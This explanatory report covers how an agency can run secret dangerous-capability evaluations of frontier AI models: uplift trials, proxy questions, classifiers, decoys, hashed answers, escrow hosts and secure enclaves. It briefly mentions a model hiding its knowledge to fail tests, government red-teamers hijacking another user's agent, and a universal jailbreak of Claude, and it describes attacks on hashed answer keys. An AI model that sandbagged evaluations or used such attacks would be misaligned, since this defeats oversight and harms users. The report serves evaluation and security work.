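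The results were less unfavourable to the models than the headline figures suggest. Participants with a model got further through most of the procedures, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A later pooled analysis estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial was also too small given how few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, and at the lower rates they got, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

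They suggest that experts write benchmark questions in expert language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when the reply is wrong. Hands-on skill presumably matters too. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

But some of the gap came from plain mistakes by the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' chat transcripts and lab notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials from a list before starting lab work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right ones, but many of them had asked for several candidates and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 began the hands-on step with a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. Their success rate was about 41%, compared with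 the 21% that the original count would imply.

Choosing the materials was purely computational, so a written test could have covered it. At least part of the apparent failure of written tests was therefore a poor choice of questions. The February result is also for models that are now well over a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that hindered the participants, and they expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

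Evidence from other studies is inconclusive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists human trials since 2023, with results ranging from no significant effect to the fourfold gain above. The trials used different models, tasks and kinds of participant, and several had ten people or fewer.

METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, explains that companies could use biology benchmark scores to help rule out a serious risk while models scored below experts. They could no longer do so once OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. METR's post, by a co-author of the laboratory trial, proposes running such trials about every six months to check how informative the benchmarks are. The trial cost $1.9 million, according to the post, compared with an estimated $0.4 million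 for one leading biology benchmark and $2.9 million for another. METR sees a shortage of people who can run such trials well as the main obstacle. Timing is also a problem, because developers launched four new frontier models during the trial.

Proxies work best for the agency as a first filter. If a model fails the questions about [organism H] even with a search tool, the agency may decide not to send the ones about [organism B]. If the model passes, as a leading one probably will, the agency learns that the real questions are worth asking, but it still needs a way to ask them without revealing them to the model's owner.

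Proxies also do more to keep hazardous material from leaking than to prevent contamination. WMDP is public, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they drew many of the biology questions from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, so a model may have memorised the answers. The agency could write private proxies and replace them each year, which is easier than replacing classified questions. But it would have to decide how closely they should resemble the real subject. A very close proxy predicts the dangerous capability well but also gives the owner a good idea of what worries the agency.

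### Turning secret knowledge into indicators

An agency can sometimes translate what it knows into a form it may lawfully share. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after nuclear weapons, has done this with Anthropic.

The work started in April 2024, when NNSA experts began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear information, as Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported. They tested it in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading model. After a year of testing, the two organisations began building a classifier to recognise worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*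 (2025).

The NNSA knew which details matter for building a weapon, but much of that knowledge is classified and couldn't be shared with Anthropic. Real conversations with Claude would have been the natural material for testing a classifier, but Anthropic couldn't hand them over because it had to protect its users' data.

Anthropic describes how they worked around this:

1. The NNSA used what it had learned from red-teaming to write a list of risk indicators, signs that separate a conversation about weapons development from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it.
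2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Starting from example prompts that the NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated synthetic test prompts, some worrying and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the number as more than 300.
4. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the labels the prompts should have had.
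5. Anthropic adjusted the classifier and they repeated the cycle.

The NNSA sent Anthropic the indicators, some example prompts and its verdicts, but kept the classified reasoning behind the indicators to itself. Anthropic sent the government synthetic prompts with their scores and did not share its users' conversations.

In the test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, since 0.73 × 94.8% + 0.27 × 100% = 96.2%. If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. Finding no false alarms among 80 prompts is encouraging, but by the usual statistical rule of thumb, the true rate could still be nearly 4%. That rate would produce many false alarms among real users, who ask about nuclear weapons mostly for innocent reasons.

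The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of real traffic. News from the Middle East prompted people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. A second system, which summarises flagged conversations together, identified them as discussions of current events. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who hadn't been told it was running.

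This is good evidence that an agency can share the practical consequences of a secret without revealing it. The agency with 200 biology questions could do something similar, but it would get a classifier that detects whether a user is asking for something dangerous, not a measurement of whether Claude could supply it. The NNSA still relied on its own experts, working in a secure environment, to measure that.

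The agency could try to turn the method into a capability test by giving the owner indicators and letting the owner write the questions. But the owner would then know every question in advance, and someone would still have to judge whether the model's replies were correct. For the most sensitive subjects, only the agency's experts can do that, and their verdicts also reveal information. If they mark one reply right and a nearly identical one wrong, the owner learns which detail matters. The NNSA's verdicts revealed less because they covered only whether a prompt was worrying.

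Indicators also have to be safe to share. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other companies could build similar classifiers. This makes sense because the NNSA had written its list to be shared. Sensitive details might be harder to remove from a list drawn from the agency's questions, because in biology an organism's name can itself be sensitive.

### Decoys

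If the agency has to send real questions, it could mix them with decoys. With 200 real questions among 1,800 decoys, a reader who picked one at random would have a 10% chance of finding a real one. Bricman suggests using decoys in tests released to the public, where "false leads" could make attackers waste effort on knowledge that may not be useful.

Decoys make a public test harder to interpret. Bricman considers a test in which 10% of the questions are high-stakes. A score of 100% would clearly be significant, but a model could score 90% while missing every high-stakes question, or 10% while getting them all right. Bricman thinks the last two outcomes are extremely unlikely. An agency that scores the replies itself avoids the problem anyway, because it knows which questions are decoys and can discard the replies to them. For the agency, the main drawback is the number of prompts, since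 ten attempts at each question would now take 20,000 instead of 2,000.

The bigger problem is that the decoys may not hide the real questions. A reader with some knowledge of the field would do better than chance at telling them apart, and the owner doesn't need such a reader because its misuse classifiers routinely examine every prompt. If the decoys look less hazardous than the real questions, the classifiers will flag mostly the real ones, and the owner will have a log that largely separates the two.

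The decoys therefore have to look as dangerous as the questions they protect. Writing decoys that really are as dangerous would defeat the purpose, so they have to be false, for example a question that assumes [procedure A] works on [organism C] when it doesn't. The same scarce experts who wrote the real questions would have to write nine convincing decoys for each real question. A capable model could also help a reader identify the decoys.

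Even good decoys only slow down someone who has copied the whole set, because it still contains all 200 real questions. Critics who write tests of this kind doubt that any plausible number of decoys would make the most hazardous questions safe to send. For classified material, the odds of picking out the real question don't matter, because an uncleared employee may not legally read a secret even when it is mixed with nine decoys.

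Decoys are more useful for hiding the pattern across questions. If the agency spreads its harmless proxy questions over many organisms and procedures, the owner will find it harder to guess which of them prompted the test. None of the questions is dangerous to read, so it does little harm if a reader identifies some of the decoys.

### Hashmarks

Bricman's main proposal is the hashmark, a public test that gives its questions in plain text but protects its reference answers by giving them only as hashes. A hash function turns any text into a string of characters that nobody can practically turn back into the text. Websites check passwords by storing only the hash of each password and comparing it with the hash of whatever the user types.

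Several experts and an auditor build the test together. In the first round, each expert writes questions and answers, hashes the answers, and sends the auditor the questions with the hashes. In the second round, the auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions without the hashes. The experts answer those they can, leave the rest blank, hash their answers in the same way, and send the hashes back.

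The auditor then drops any question that too few experts answered or on which their hashes differ. If several experts independently wrote "[correction D]", their hashes will be identical, so the auditor can confirm that they agree without learning the answer. Finally, it publishes the remaining questions and hashes. Anyone can put the questions to a model, hash its answers and count the matches.

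An attacker will try to guess the answers by hashing a list of likely ones, perhaps the names of 100,000 common chemicals, and looking for a match. Bricman borrows two defences from password storage.

The first is a salt, which is extra text hashed along with the answer. Here the salt is the question itself, so the same chemical name gives a different hash for each question. The attacker therefore has to hash the 100,000 names again for every question, instead of hashing them once and looking up all the answers in the same table.

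The second defence is to use a hash function that is slow on purpose. Bricman gives settings for one such function, argon2id, with which each hash takes about a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. Each hash also needs 100 MiB of memory, which makes it harder to speed up the attack with specialised chips.

At that rate, hashing 100,000 candidates for one question takes 100,000 minutes on one core, or about 69 days. But the guesses are independent, so an attacker can divide them among all available cores. With 1,000 cores, the search takes 100 minutes.

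A language model can also shorten the list. A model whose first guess is rarely right may still include the right answer in its best 100, and hashing all 100 takes 100 minutes on one core. The table applies these rates to the agency's 200 questions.

| Who is hashing | Guesses per question | One question, one core | One question, 1,000 cores | 200 questions, 1,000 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest tester | 1 | 1 minute | 1 minute | 1 minute |
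| Attacker with a list of names | 100,000 | 69 days | 100 minutes | 14 days |
| Attacker with a model's best guesses | 100 | 100 minutes | 1 minute | 20 minutes |

These times are for going through each list in full. An attacker whose list contains the answer would find it about halfway through on average, or sooner if the model has put its most likely guesses first.

Slowing the hash further would multiply the time in every row by the same factor, including the honest tester's. It wouldn't restore the gap between a blind search and an informed one, which the model closes. As models improve, their shortlists get better, which weakens the protection for hashes that are already public and can't be withdrawn.

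Bricman accepts that slow hashing and salting are the only defences here against a model's guesses. Bricman writes that the aim is to make the search require enough computation that an attacker will look elsewhere, and that a model that finds the answer within 100 tries arguably had some of the knowledge already. This argument has some merit, but the hash adds something the model lacked, which is a way to check which answer is right. With the hashmark, someone who has 100 plausible answers to a question about [organism B] can find the right one in an afternoon, while testing each one in a laboratory could take months.

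Showing testers only a total score would not solve this, because an attacker could change one answer at a time and see whether the total went up or down. Bricman points out this weakness in possible later versions of the scheme.

### Which answers can be hashed

The method also limits which questions a test can include. Answers that differ by even one character have unrelated hashes, so "Canberra" and "canberra" would not match unless everyone had agreed on capitalization beforehand. No simple rule would make "wait two hours" match "leave it for 120 minutes". Bricman therefore recommends questions with a narrow, unambiguous answer, such as the standard name of a chemical or its structure in a fixed notation.

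The answer must also be hard to guess. An attacker can solve a yes-or-no question by computing two hashes and a four-option question by computing four, so hashing would not protect the answers to WMDP's multiple-choice questions.

Few of the agency's questions would fit these rules. Its experts ask what a technician should change when [procedure A] goes wrong, and a good reply might take a paragraph. The rubric gives half a point for [partial correction E], but hashed answers can only be marked right or wrong. Bricman sees one benefit in all-or-nothing scores, which give an attacker less to work with when training a model to answer such questions. The agreement filter would remove more of the questions, because experts who agree on the remedy would rarely describe it in the same words. The remaining questions would test recall of names more than the troubleshooting skill the agency wants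 to measure.

### The questions stay readable

A hashmark does not protect the questions. They reveal as much as they would in an API test, but to the public as well as the model's owner. Bricman worries that publishing them could point people towards dangerous subjects, and that hiding the answers so conspicuously might encourage people to look harder.

When the agency tests through an API, it can already keep the reference answers on its own computers. A hashmark helps when the scoring has to happen on somebody else's machine. An owner could use one to test a model privately before any outsider has access, and many developers could use the same one without asking the agency to mark their work. But they would have to want an honest result, because an owner could still announce a false score. A model that hid its knowledge would also fail to match the hashes.

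Bricman also considers ways to hide the questions. One is to rewrite them in a form that a model understands and a person doesn't, but a person could then ask a model to translate them back. Another is to release the test in stages, so that the correct answers to the first batch unlock the second. Only someone who already had a good deal of expertise, or had a model with it, could read the later questions. The drawback for the agency is that an owner with a more capable model gets to read more of the secret questions.

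Some people who discussed the proposal suggested giving both the model and the questions to a trusted third party. Cryptographers are also working on models that can compute on encrypted questions. Either approach would change where or how the model runs without changing the questions.

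## Moving the model or the testers out of the owner's view

The agency can use its 200 questions as its experts wrote them if someone other than the model's owner runs the model on them. The owner would then have to send the weights to the agency or to a third party that both sides trust. If the owner won't let the weights leave, the two sides can still negotiate to have either company employees with security clearances or agency staff run the tests inside the company.

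### Running the weights on the evaluator's machines

With an open-weight model, this is simple. The agency downloads the weights, copies them to a computer with no internet connection and asks its questions there. The owner learns at most that somebody downloaded a file that many others also download.

NIST lists a CAISI evaluation of several leading models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so CAISI could test the models without sending the company any questions. A US agency would probably not want to send questions about national security to a server in China.

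A government could easily obtain the hardware. DeepSeek's R1 model has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. They fit on a standard server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each.

Isolation makes some tests less realistic, though, because the model can't search the web as an attacker's model could. If the agency allowed searches, they would probably mention [procedure A] and [organism B], and the search company would then receive the hazardous material instead of the model's owner. The agency could build an offline library for the model to search, but this takes work, and the library will lack some of what is on the web. If a second model scores the replies, it has to run on the isolated machine too.

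An evaluator that has only the weights also can't test the whole product. The classifiers that block dangerous requests are often separate programs that run alongside the model. Without them, the agency can still find out what hazardous information the model contains, but not what the public could get from the product.

Owners of closed models can cite a precedent when they refuse to share weights. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Nobody had to break into Meta to get them, and Meta could not recall the copies. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to human and technical errors and inadequate protections.

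### Closed models on government networks

Some owners have nevertheless allowed closed models onto isolated government computers, mainly for officials to use. In 2024 Microsoft announced that it was running GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on a cloud cut off from the internet. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for researchers at the three US nuclear weapons laboratories. It said that its own researchers with security clearances would advise on safety in the nuclear security work.

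An agency with a copy like the one at Los Alamos could run its 200 questions without the owner seeing them, if the contract allowed it. But a copy installed for everyday work may be months older than the model the owner is about to release. To test before each release, the agency would need a new copy each time, probably one without safeguards.

The government's testing agreements come closer to this. CAISI made the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST announced that the new agreements support testing in classified environments and that evaluators from across government may take part. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that Microsoft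 made a similar agreement with the UK's AI Security Institute.

NIST's announcement left out whether the companies hand over weights and who can read the logs. "Classified environment" could describe quite different arrangements:

- A company copies its weights to a government network. Government administrators control the logs, and the company sees only what they choose to send it.
- A cloud provider runs the model in a data centre built for classified work. The provider's cleared staff maintain the machines and may be able to read the logs.
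- Cleared employees of the model's owner run the model on an isolated system. The owner as a whole doesn't receive the prompts, but some of its staff could.

The agency could lawfully use any of these for its 200 questions if everyone with access had the right clearance. Copying the weights to a government network is the only one that would keep the questions from everyone outside government.

A newer programme has the same gap. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It orders a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing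 them to other trusted partners.

That access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure, all of which protect the developer's model. The order sets no equivalent requirements to protect the government's test. It also doesn't define "access", which could mean anything from an API account to a copy of the weights.

The details may exist but not be public. The White House finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that officials discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic and don't plan to release the details. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's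 deputy director also wouldn't say which companies were taking part.

Some of this secrecy seems unnecessary. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that export-control rules have for decades combined public thresholds with classified methods of assessment, and wants the same for the criteria that trigger a review. The government could also publish who may hold the weights and read the logs without revealing the test questions.

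### A neutral host for both secrets

In discussions of Bricman's hashmarks, people suggested using a trusted third party. It would work like an escrow company, which holds money for a buyer and a seller until a sale goes through. The agency would send the third party the 200 questions, and the owner would send it a copy of the model. The third party would run the test on its own secure computers, report the result, delete everything and prove to both sides that it had done so.

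Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning competitions, already does something similar without the security. Competitors submit a model, and Kaggle returns its score on data they have never seen.

NIST launched a more careful version in July 2026. Its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes a programme that tests volunteers' models on hidden data in a "sequestered" environment, so that nobody can train on the test. Developers can't access the data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) describes the programme as meant for organisations that supply data as well as those that build models.

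AITE is good evidence that a neutral body can keep a test unseen, but weaker evidence about containment, because its first tasks (on quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos) are harmless. NIST's computers would become a much more attractive target if they held the agency's questions and an unreleased model from Anthropic or OpenAI.

The main weakness of escrow is that the host holds both the questions and the weights during the test, so a thief who wants both has to break into only one organisation instead of two. A host that worked for three agencies and five model owners might at times hold the secrets of all eight. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises a similar concern about Executive Order 14409, warning that concentrating sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract malicious actors.

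Quick deletion would shorten the period of danger, but the host would struggle as much as the owner to prove that no copy survived. The host could destroy the disks while both sides watched, which is more convincing than a promise but wouldn't rule out copies made earlier. In the simplest version of the proposal, the host can't prove deletion and instead signs very strict non-disclosure agreements with both sides.

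Using a host also limits how the test can be scored and run. If the host scores the replies, it needs the reference answers and the rubric as well as the questions. If it sends them to the agency instead, the owner has to accept that a large sample of its model's output will leave the host's premises. A fixed set of 200 questions can run unattended, but red-teamers read each reply before deciding what to try next, so they would have to work at the host's premises or connect remotely.

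Moving the model also takes work. Owners run their largest models on hardware and software that they have adapted to each other, and a version that the host set up badly might score lower than the real one. One suggestion is to leave the model in the owner's data centre and send an official, perhaps from an international body, to oversee the test and take responsibility for deleting the questions and logs. But an official can't watch every disk and cable in the owner's building.

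Bucknall and colleagues count it as an advantage that an intermediary needs no new technology. They expect the difficulty to be political, since owners would have to give up some control over the evaluation and both sides would have to believe the intermediary was unbiased.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that research centres funded by the US government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess models for the programme under Executive Order 14409. These centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would test. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

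The proposal is meant to provide a check on the NSA, which under the order both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The same features would suit an escrow host, but they would reassure an agency more than a model owner. A centre that depends on defence contracts may not look neutral to a company in a dispute with the government, and would look even less neutral to a foreign company.

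Private companies have conflicts of interest too. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a 600-question chemistry test it had built with CAISI. Meta, whose models compete with those of Google and OpenAI, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. Google and OpenAI might reasonably hesitate to give Scale their models' weights.

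CAISI could be the host itself, but guarding several companies' weights would be a large new job for an organisation of its size. Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* gives CAISI's new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has no permanent director, has stopped publishing its regular assessments and receives about $10 million a year, according to HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*.

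A secure enclave would avoid the need for a trusted host by having the hardware keep each side's secret from the other.

### Cleared employees and visiting evaluators

The weights can stay where they are if the owner has employees with the right clearances. The agency gives those employees the questions, they run the test on a machine isolated from the rest of the company, and the agency then takes the logs away.

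Engineers may need clearances more than scientists do, because anyone who can administer the machine can probably read its memory or copy its disk. The agency therefore has to include even the engineers who repair it overnight. Each extra person adds a risk of a leak, but with only one or two cleared engineers, a single illness could stop the test. The company also needs a room and computers that the government has approved for classified work.

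Clearances contain the material reasonably well, since a cleared employee who leaks it can go to prison. They are less effective at hiding the test from the model's developers, because some of the cleared employees may help train the next model. An employee who knows that the agency worries about [procedure A] might, with good intentions, train the next model to be especially cautious about it. The model would then do better on the test than on dangers the agency had left out.

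The other option is for evaluators to work inside the company, either in person or with the kind of access its own staff have, so that they can study far more than the model's replies. In 2025 OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models with no guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to the models that monitor for misuse, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*. Anthropic gave US and UK government researchers access to its classifiers. The AI Security Institute says in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that its evaluations benefited from this deeper access.

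CyberScoop's account suggests that the effort was worthwhile. US testers found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers first thought that existing protections made the vulnerabilities useless to an attacker, but the testers combined them with a known hijacking technique and took over another user's agent half the time. Government researchers also found a universal jailbreak for Claude, one that works on many different requests. It was serious enough that Anthropic rebuilt its safeguards instead of patching them. Anthropic concluded that deeper access can help testers find more sophisticated flaws.

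The testers had to tell OpenAI and Anthropic how these attacks worked so the companies could fix the problems. But Anthropic can learn that its model contains too much biological knowledge without reading [correction D].

Visiting evaluators who wanted to keep their methods private would still be working on the owner's systems. Bucknall and colleagues looked at several proposals for giving outsiders deeper access to a model while its weights stay on the owner's servers, and found that the proposals mostly protect the owner. In one of them, the owner must read and approve all code the evaluator wants to run. This gives the evaluator more access to the model than an API customer has, but perhaps less privacy.

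Some owners think they should see more of the test so that they can help the evaluator. After the evaluator now called METR tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic's staff wrote that they could have helped it find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that owners often know best how to test their own models, but reply that an owner could provide much of the same help by telling the evaluator more about the model. They think independence may be worth the time the evaluator might then waste rediscovering what the owner already knew.

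So an agency might reasonably send red-teamers into the company to attack the safeguards and share what they find, while keeping the classified questions for a copy of the model on a government network.

### What owners fear from an evaluator

How much access an owner will offer depends on what it thinks could go wrong. Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, present a matrix that rates how much each kind of access contributes to each security risk. "High" means the access is a primary route to the harm, "medium" that it makes the harm meaningfully easier, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. The table below shows part of the matrix.

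| Evaluator's access | Model theft | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading replies | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading weights and other internals | High | Medium | High | Not rated |
| Changing weights and other internals | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | Medium | High | Not rated |
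| Computers that run the model | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

These ratings are expert judgements drawn from workshops, published research and reported incidents, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Google supported the project. It covers closed models and evaluators outside government, so it doesn't directly address the agency's case, although a model owner would probably have much the same fears about a government tester.

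The matrix helps explain why owners prefer to offer an API. Even prompt access carries a medium risk of theft, because someone who collects enough replies can train an imitation of the model. The risk rises to high if evaluators can read the weights, and an evaluator who can change the weights could also remove the safeguards or plant a hidden flaw.

An evaluator would fill in parts of the table differently. Hurel and colleagues rate accidental exposure as low when an evaluator sends prompts, because they are considering what might leak about the model's weaknesses. But the agency reveals a prompt to the owner every time it sends one through an API.

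The row on evaluation data and results comes closest to the evaluator's concerns. Hurel and colleagues rate accidental exposure as high there because sensitive findings and methods could get out. But they worry mostly about hostile states, criminals, competitors and insiders, and don't treat the model's owner as someone a test might need protection from.

Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing the evaluator's sessions to prevent model theft, and reviewing the pattern of its queries to stop anyone reconstructing how the model works. Both are sensible precautions for the owner, but both could expose the agency's questions to the owner's staff. The paper also makes the developer responsible for every technical control, including the secure environments meant to prevent accidental leaks. An agency that accepted all these controls would be relying on the owner to keep its own staff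 from seeing the test.

Some of the other controls have no drawback for the evaluator, such as hardware security keys, logins that expire automatically and a checklist for closing accounts. An agency could accept these and ask in return that any session log stay encrypted with a key the agency holds, or that a cleared official review it.

### Where the law decides

For some material the two sides have less to negotiate, because the law already limits who may hold it.

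Nuclear weapons information is the strictest case. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 classifies most information about the design of nuclear weapons from the moment it exists, even if the government had no part in producing it. The Act calls this information Restricted Data, and lawyers call it "born secret". Only people with a clearance and a need to know may see it, so a test that contains it can't go through an ordinary API.

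The model's replies may also be a problem. If a model correctly worked out a classified design detail, its reply would arguably be Restricted Data as soon as the model produced it, and so would the owner's log of it. The test therefore belongs on a government network, or on approved machines that only cleared people run. The NNSA's tests of Claude, for example, took place in a top secret environment.

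Export controls are looser but easier to break by mistake. US rules on arms exports cover technical data, such as information needed to design or produce listed weapons. Showing this data to a foreign national can count as an export even if that person is in the United States. Before sending a question containing such data to an American company, the agency would have to know the nationality of every engineer, content reviewer and contractor who might read it. AI companies hire from all over the world, so the agency often couldn't use the ordinary service. A small team of only US citizens and permanent residents could handle the material without clearances, as long as it isn't also classified.

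US rules don't treat sending unclassified technical data as an export if the data stays encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient and meets some other conditions. This helps an agency move its questions between its own offices, but it helps much less with an API test, because the owner's server has to decrypt the questions.

Export controls can also apply to the model. De Mooy mentions a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models in the summer of 2026 under an export control order. An American company would need to check that it could lawfully send its weights to a British institute.

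Images of child sexual abuse raise a different problem, because the prompts may reveal very little and the danger is in what the model produces. In the UK it is a crime to make or possess such an image, including a realistic computer-generated one, so a tester who got a model to produce one would have committed the crime. Handing the weights to an outside tester would only change who risked prosecution.

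In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill to deal with this. It would let ministers authorise AI companies and child-safety organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce these images. The government also planned to bring together experts to work out how to keep illegal material from leaking and protect the testers' wellbeing. Under such a scheme, the owner and the evaluator would choose where to run the test mainly according to which of them was authorised to hold the results.

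## How a secure enclave hides the prompts and the weights from each other's owners

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, keeps data encrypted in a computer's memory, so it could do an escrow host's job without either side having to trust the machine's operator. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* dates the small enclave in Apple's phones to 2013, but enclaves that can hold a large language model are much newer.

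Trask and colleagues base a double-blind evaluation on an enclave, in which the model's owner cannot see the prompts and the evaluator cannot see the weights. The hardware by itself only protects a customer from the company that rents out the computers, so protecting the owner and the evaluator from each other takes extra software and some negotiation.

### What the chip does

If the agency rents a computer from a cloud provider, the provider could read the agency's data, or it could run a different program from the one the agency asked for and send back false results. An enclave should prevent both.

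When Intel or AMD makes a suitable processor, it burns unique secret numbers into the chip. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key, which it uses to sign messages, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for each chip's public key. The agency can therefore distinguish a genuine chip from a program imitating one, as long as the chip's numbers stay secret and the manufacturer keeps its own certification keys secure.

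The chip protects the data with a separate key, which it generates each time an enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. The processor works on readable data internally but encrypts everything the enclave puts in the computer's memory, so an engineer who copied the memory would get unreadable data. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk, using keys that exist only in the protected memory.

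Deletion is much easier to verify with an enclave than under a contract. Once the chip has destroyed the keys, any encrypted copy left in a backup or on a discarded disk is unreadable, so nobody has to find it. The agency still needs to know that the program inside the enclave never sent out a readable copy.

Large models run mostly on GPUs, which are separate from the main processor, so the protection must extend to them. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes how Nvidia's H100 and later GPUs do this. The GPU exchanges encrypted data with the main processor, isolates its own memory from the rest of the machine and produces its own signed report. It must be paired with a processor that also supports enclaves, and trust in the whole system starts from that processor.

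An owner with older GPUs could instead attach one to an enclave on the main processor. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, warns that this approach isn't fully secure because data travels to the GPU unencrypted.

### Checking which software is running

Encrypted memory is little use if the enclave runs the wrong software. A remote-login program, for example, might let an administrator read the 200 questions. The enclave therefore has to run a cut-down version of ordinary server software, with no support for a keyboard, screen or remote login and with tight limits on outgoing messages.

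The agency can't inspect the machine in person, so it relies on attestation, a hardware-signed report of which software the enclave is running. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next, called a measurement, before handing over control. The layers run from the firmware through the operating system to the test program. Adding even a single line that allows remote login changes that layer's hash. The chip signs all the measurements, and neither the cloud provider nor the person who launched the enclave can forge the signature.

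The measurements have to cover everything that can affect the program. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an enclave service that loaded some configuration files after taking its measurements. An insider at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, could have used those files to load malicious code, and the enclave's report would still have looked correct.

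A dishonest operator could also save a genuine report, install different software and then present the old report. To prevent this, the agency sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before, and accepts only a report that includes it, which rules out any report made before the agency chose the number.

The operator might instead get a fresh report from a genuine enclave but divert the questions to another machine. To prevent this, the enclave generates a new pair of keys when it starts and puts the public key in its report. The agency uses that key to set up an encrypted connection, and only the enclave that produced the report has the private key needed to read the questions.

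A measurement identifies a program but does not show what the program does. To find out, the agency needs source code it can read and a way to confirm that the measured program was compiled from it. Compiling the same source twice often produces slightly different files, for example because the compiler inserts the date. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the published source gets the same file and the same measurement.

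The agency can do this itself or ask someone it trusts. One honest person can expose a substitution by rebuilding the software and publishing a different measurement. If a reproducible build isn't possible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, or using a program that a third party has built and checked. They add that if one party alone controls the build, the others can't be sure what that party added, even if no intruder has touched it.

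The agency sends data only after confirming that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, the report contains the agency's nonce and every measurement matches its expected value. The owner separately makes the same checks before sending the weights. Both need a current list of expected values. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of the evidence depends partly on how fresh that list is.

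The lowest layers of software are an exception, because Intel and AMD keep the code that runs inside their processors closed and nobody else can rebuild it. The report does include the code's version, so the agency can reject an outdated one. Trask and colleagues add that this code is the same for every customer, so an operator can't plant a special version to spy on one of them. Their own 2026 pilot provided less assurance, because the parties couldn't independently rebuild Google's operating system for the enclave and used Google's services to sign and verify the report.

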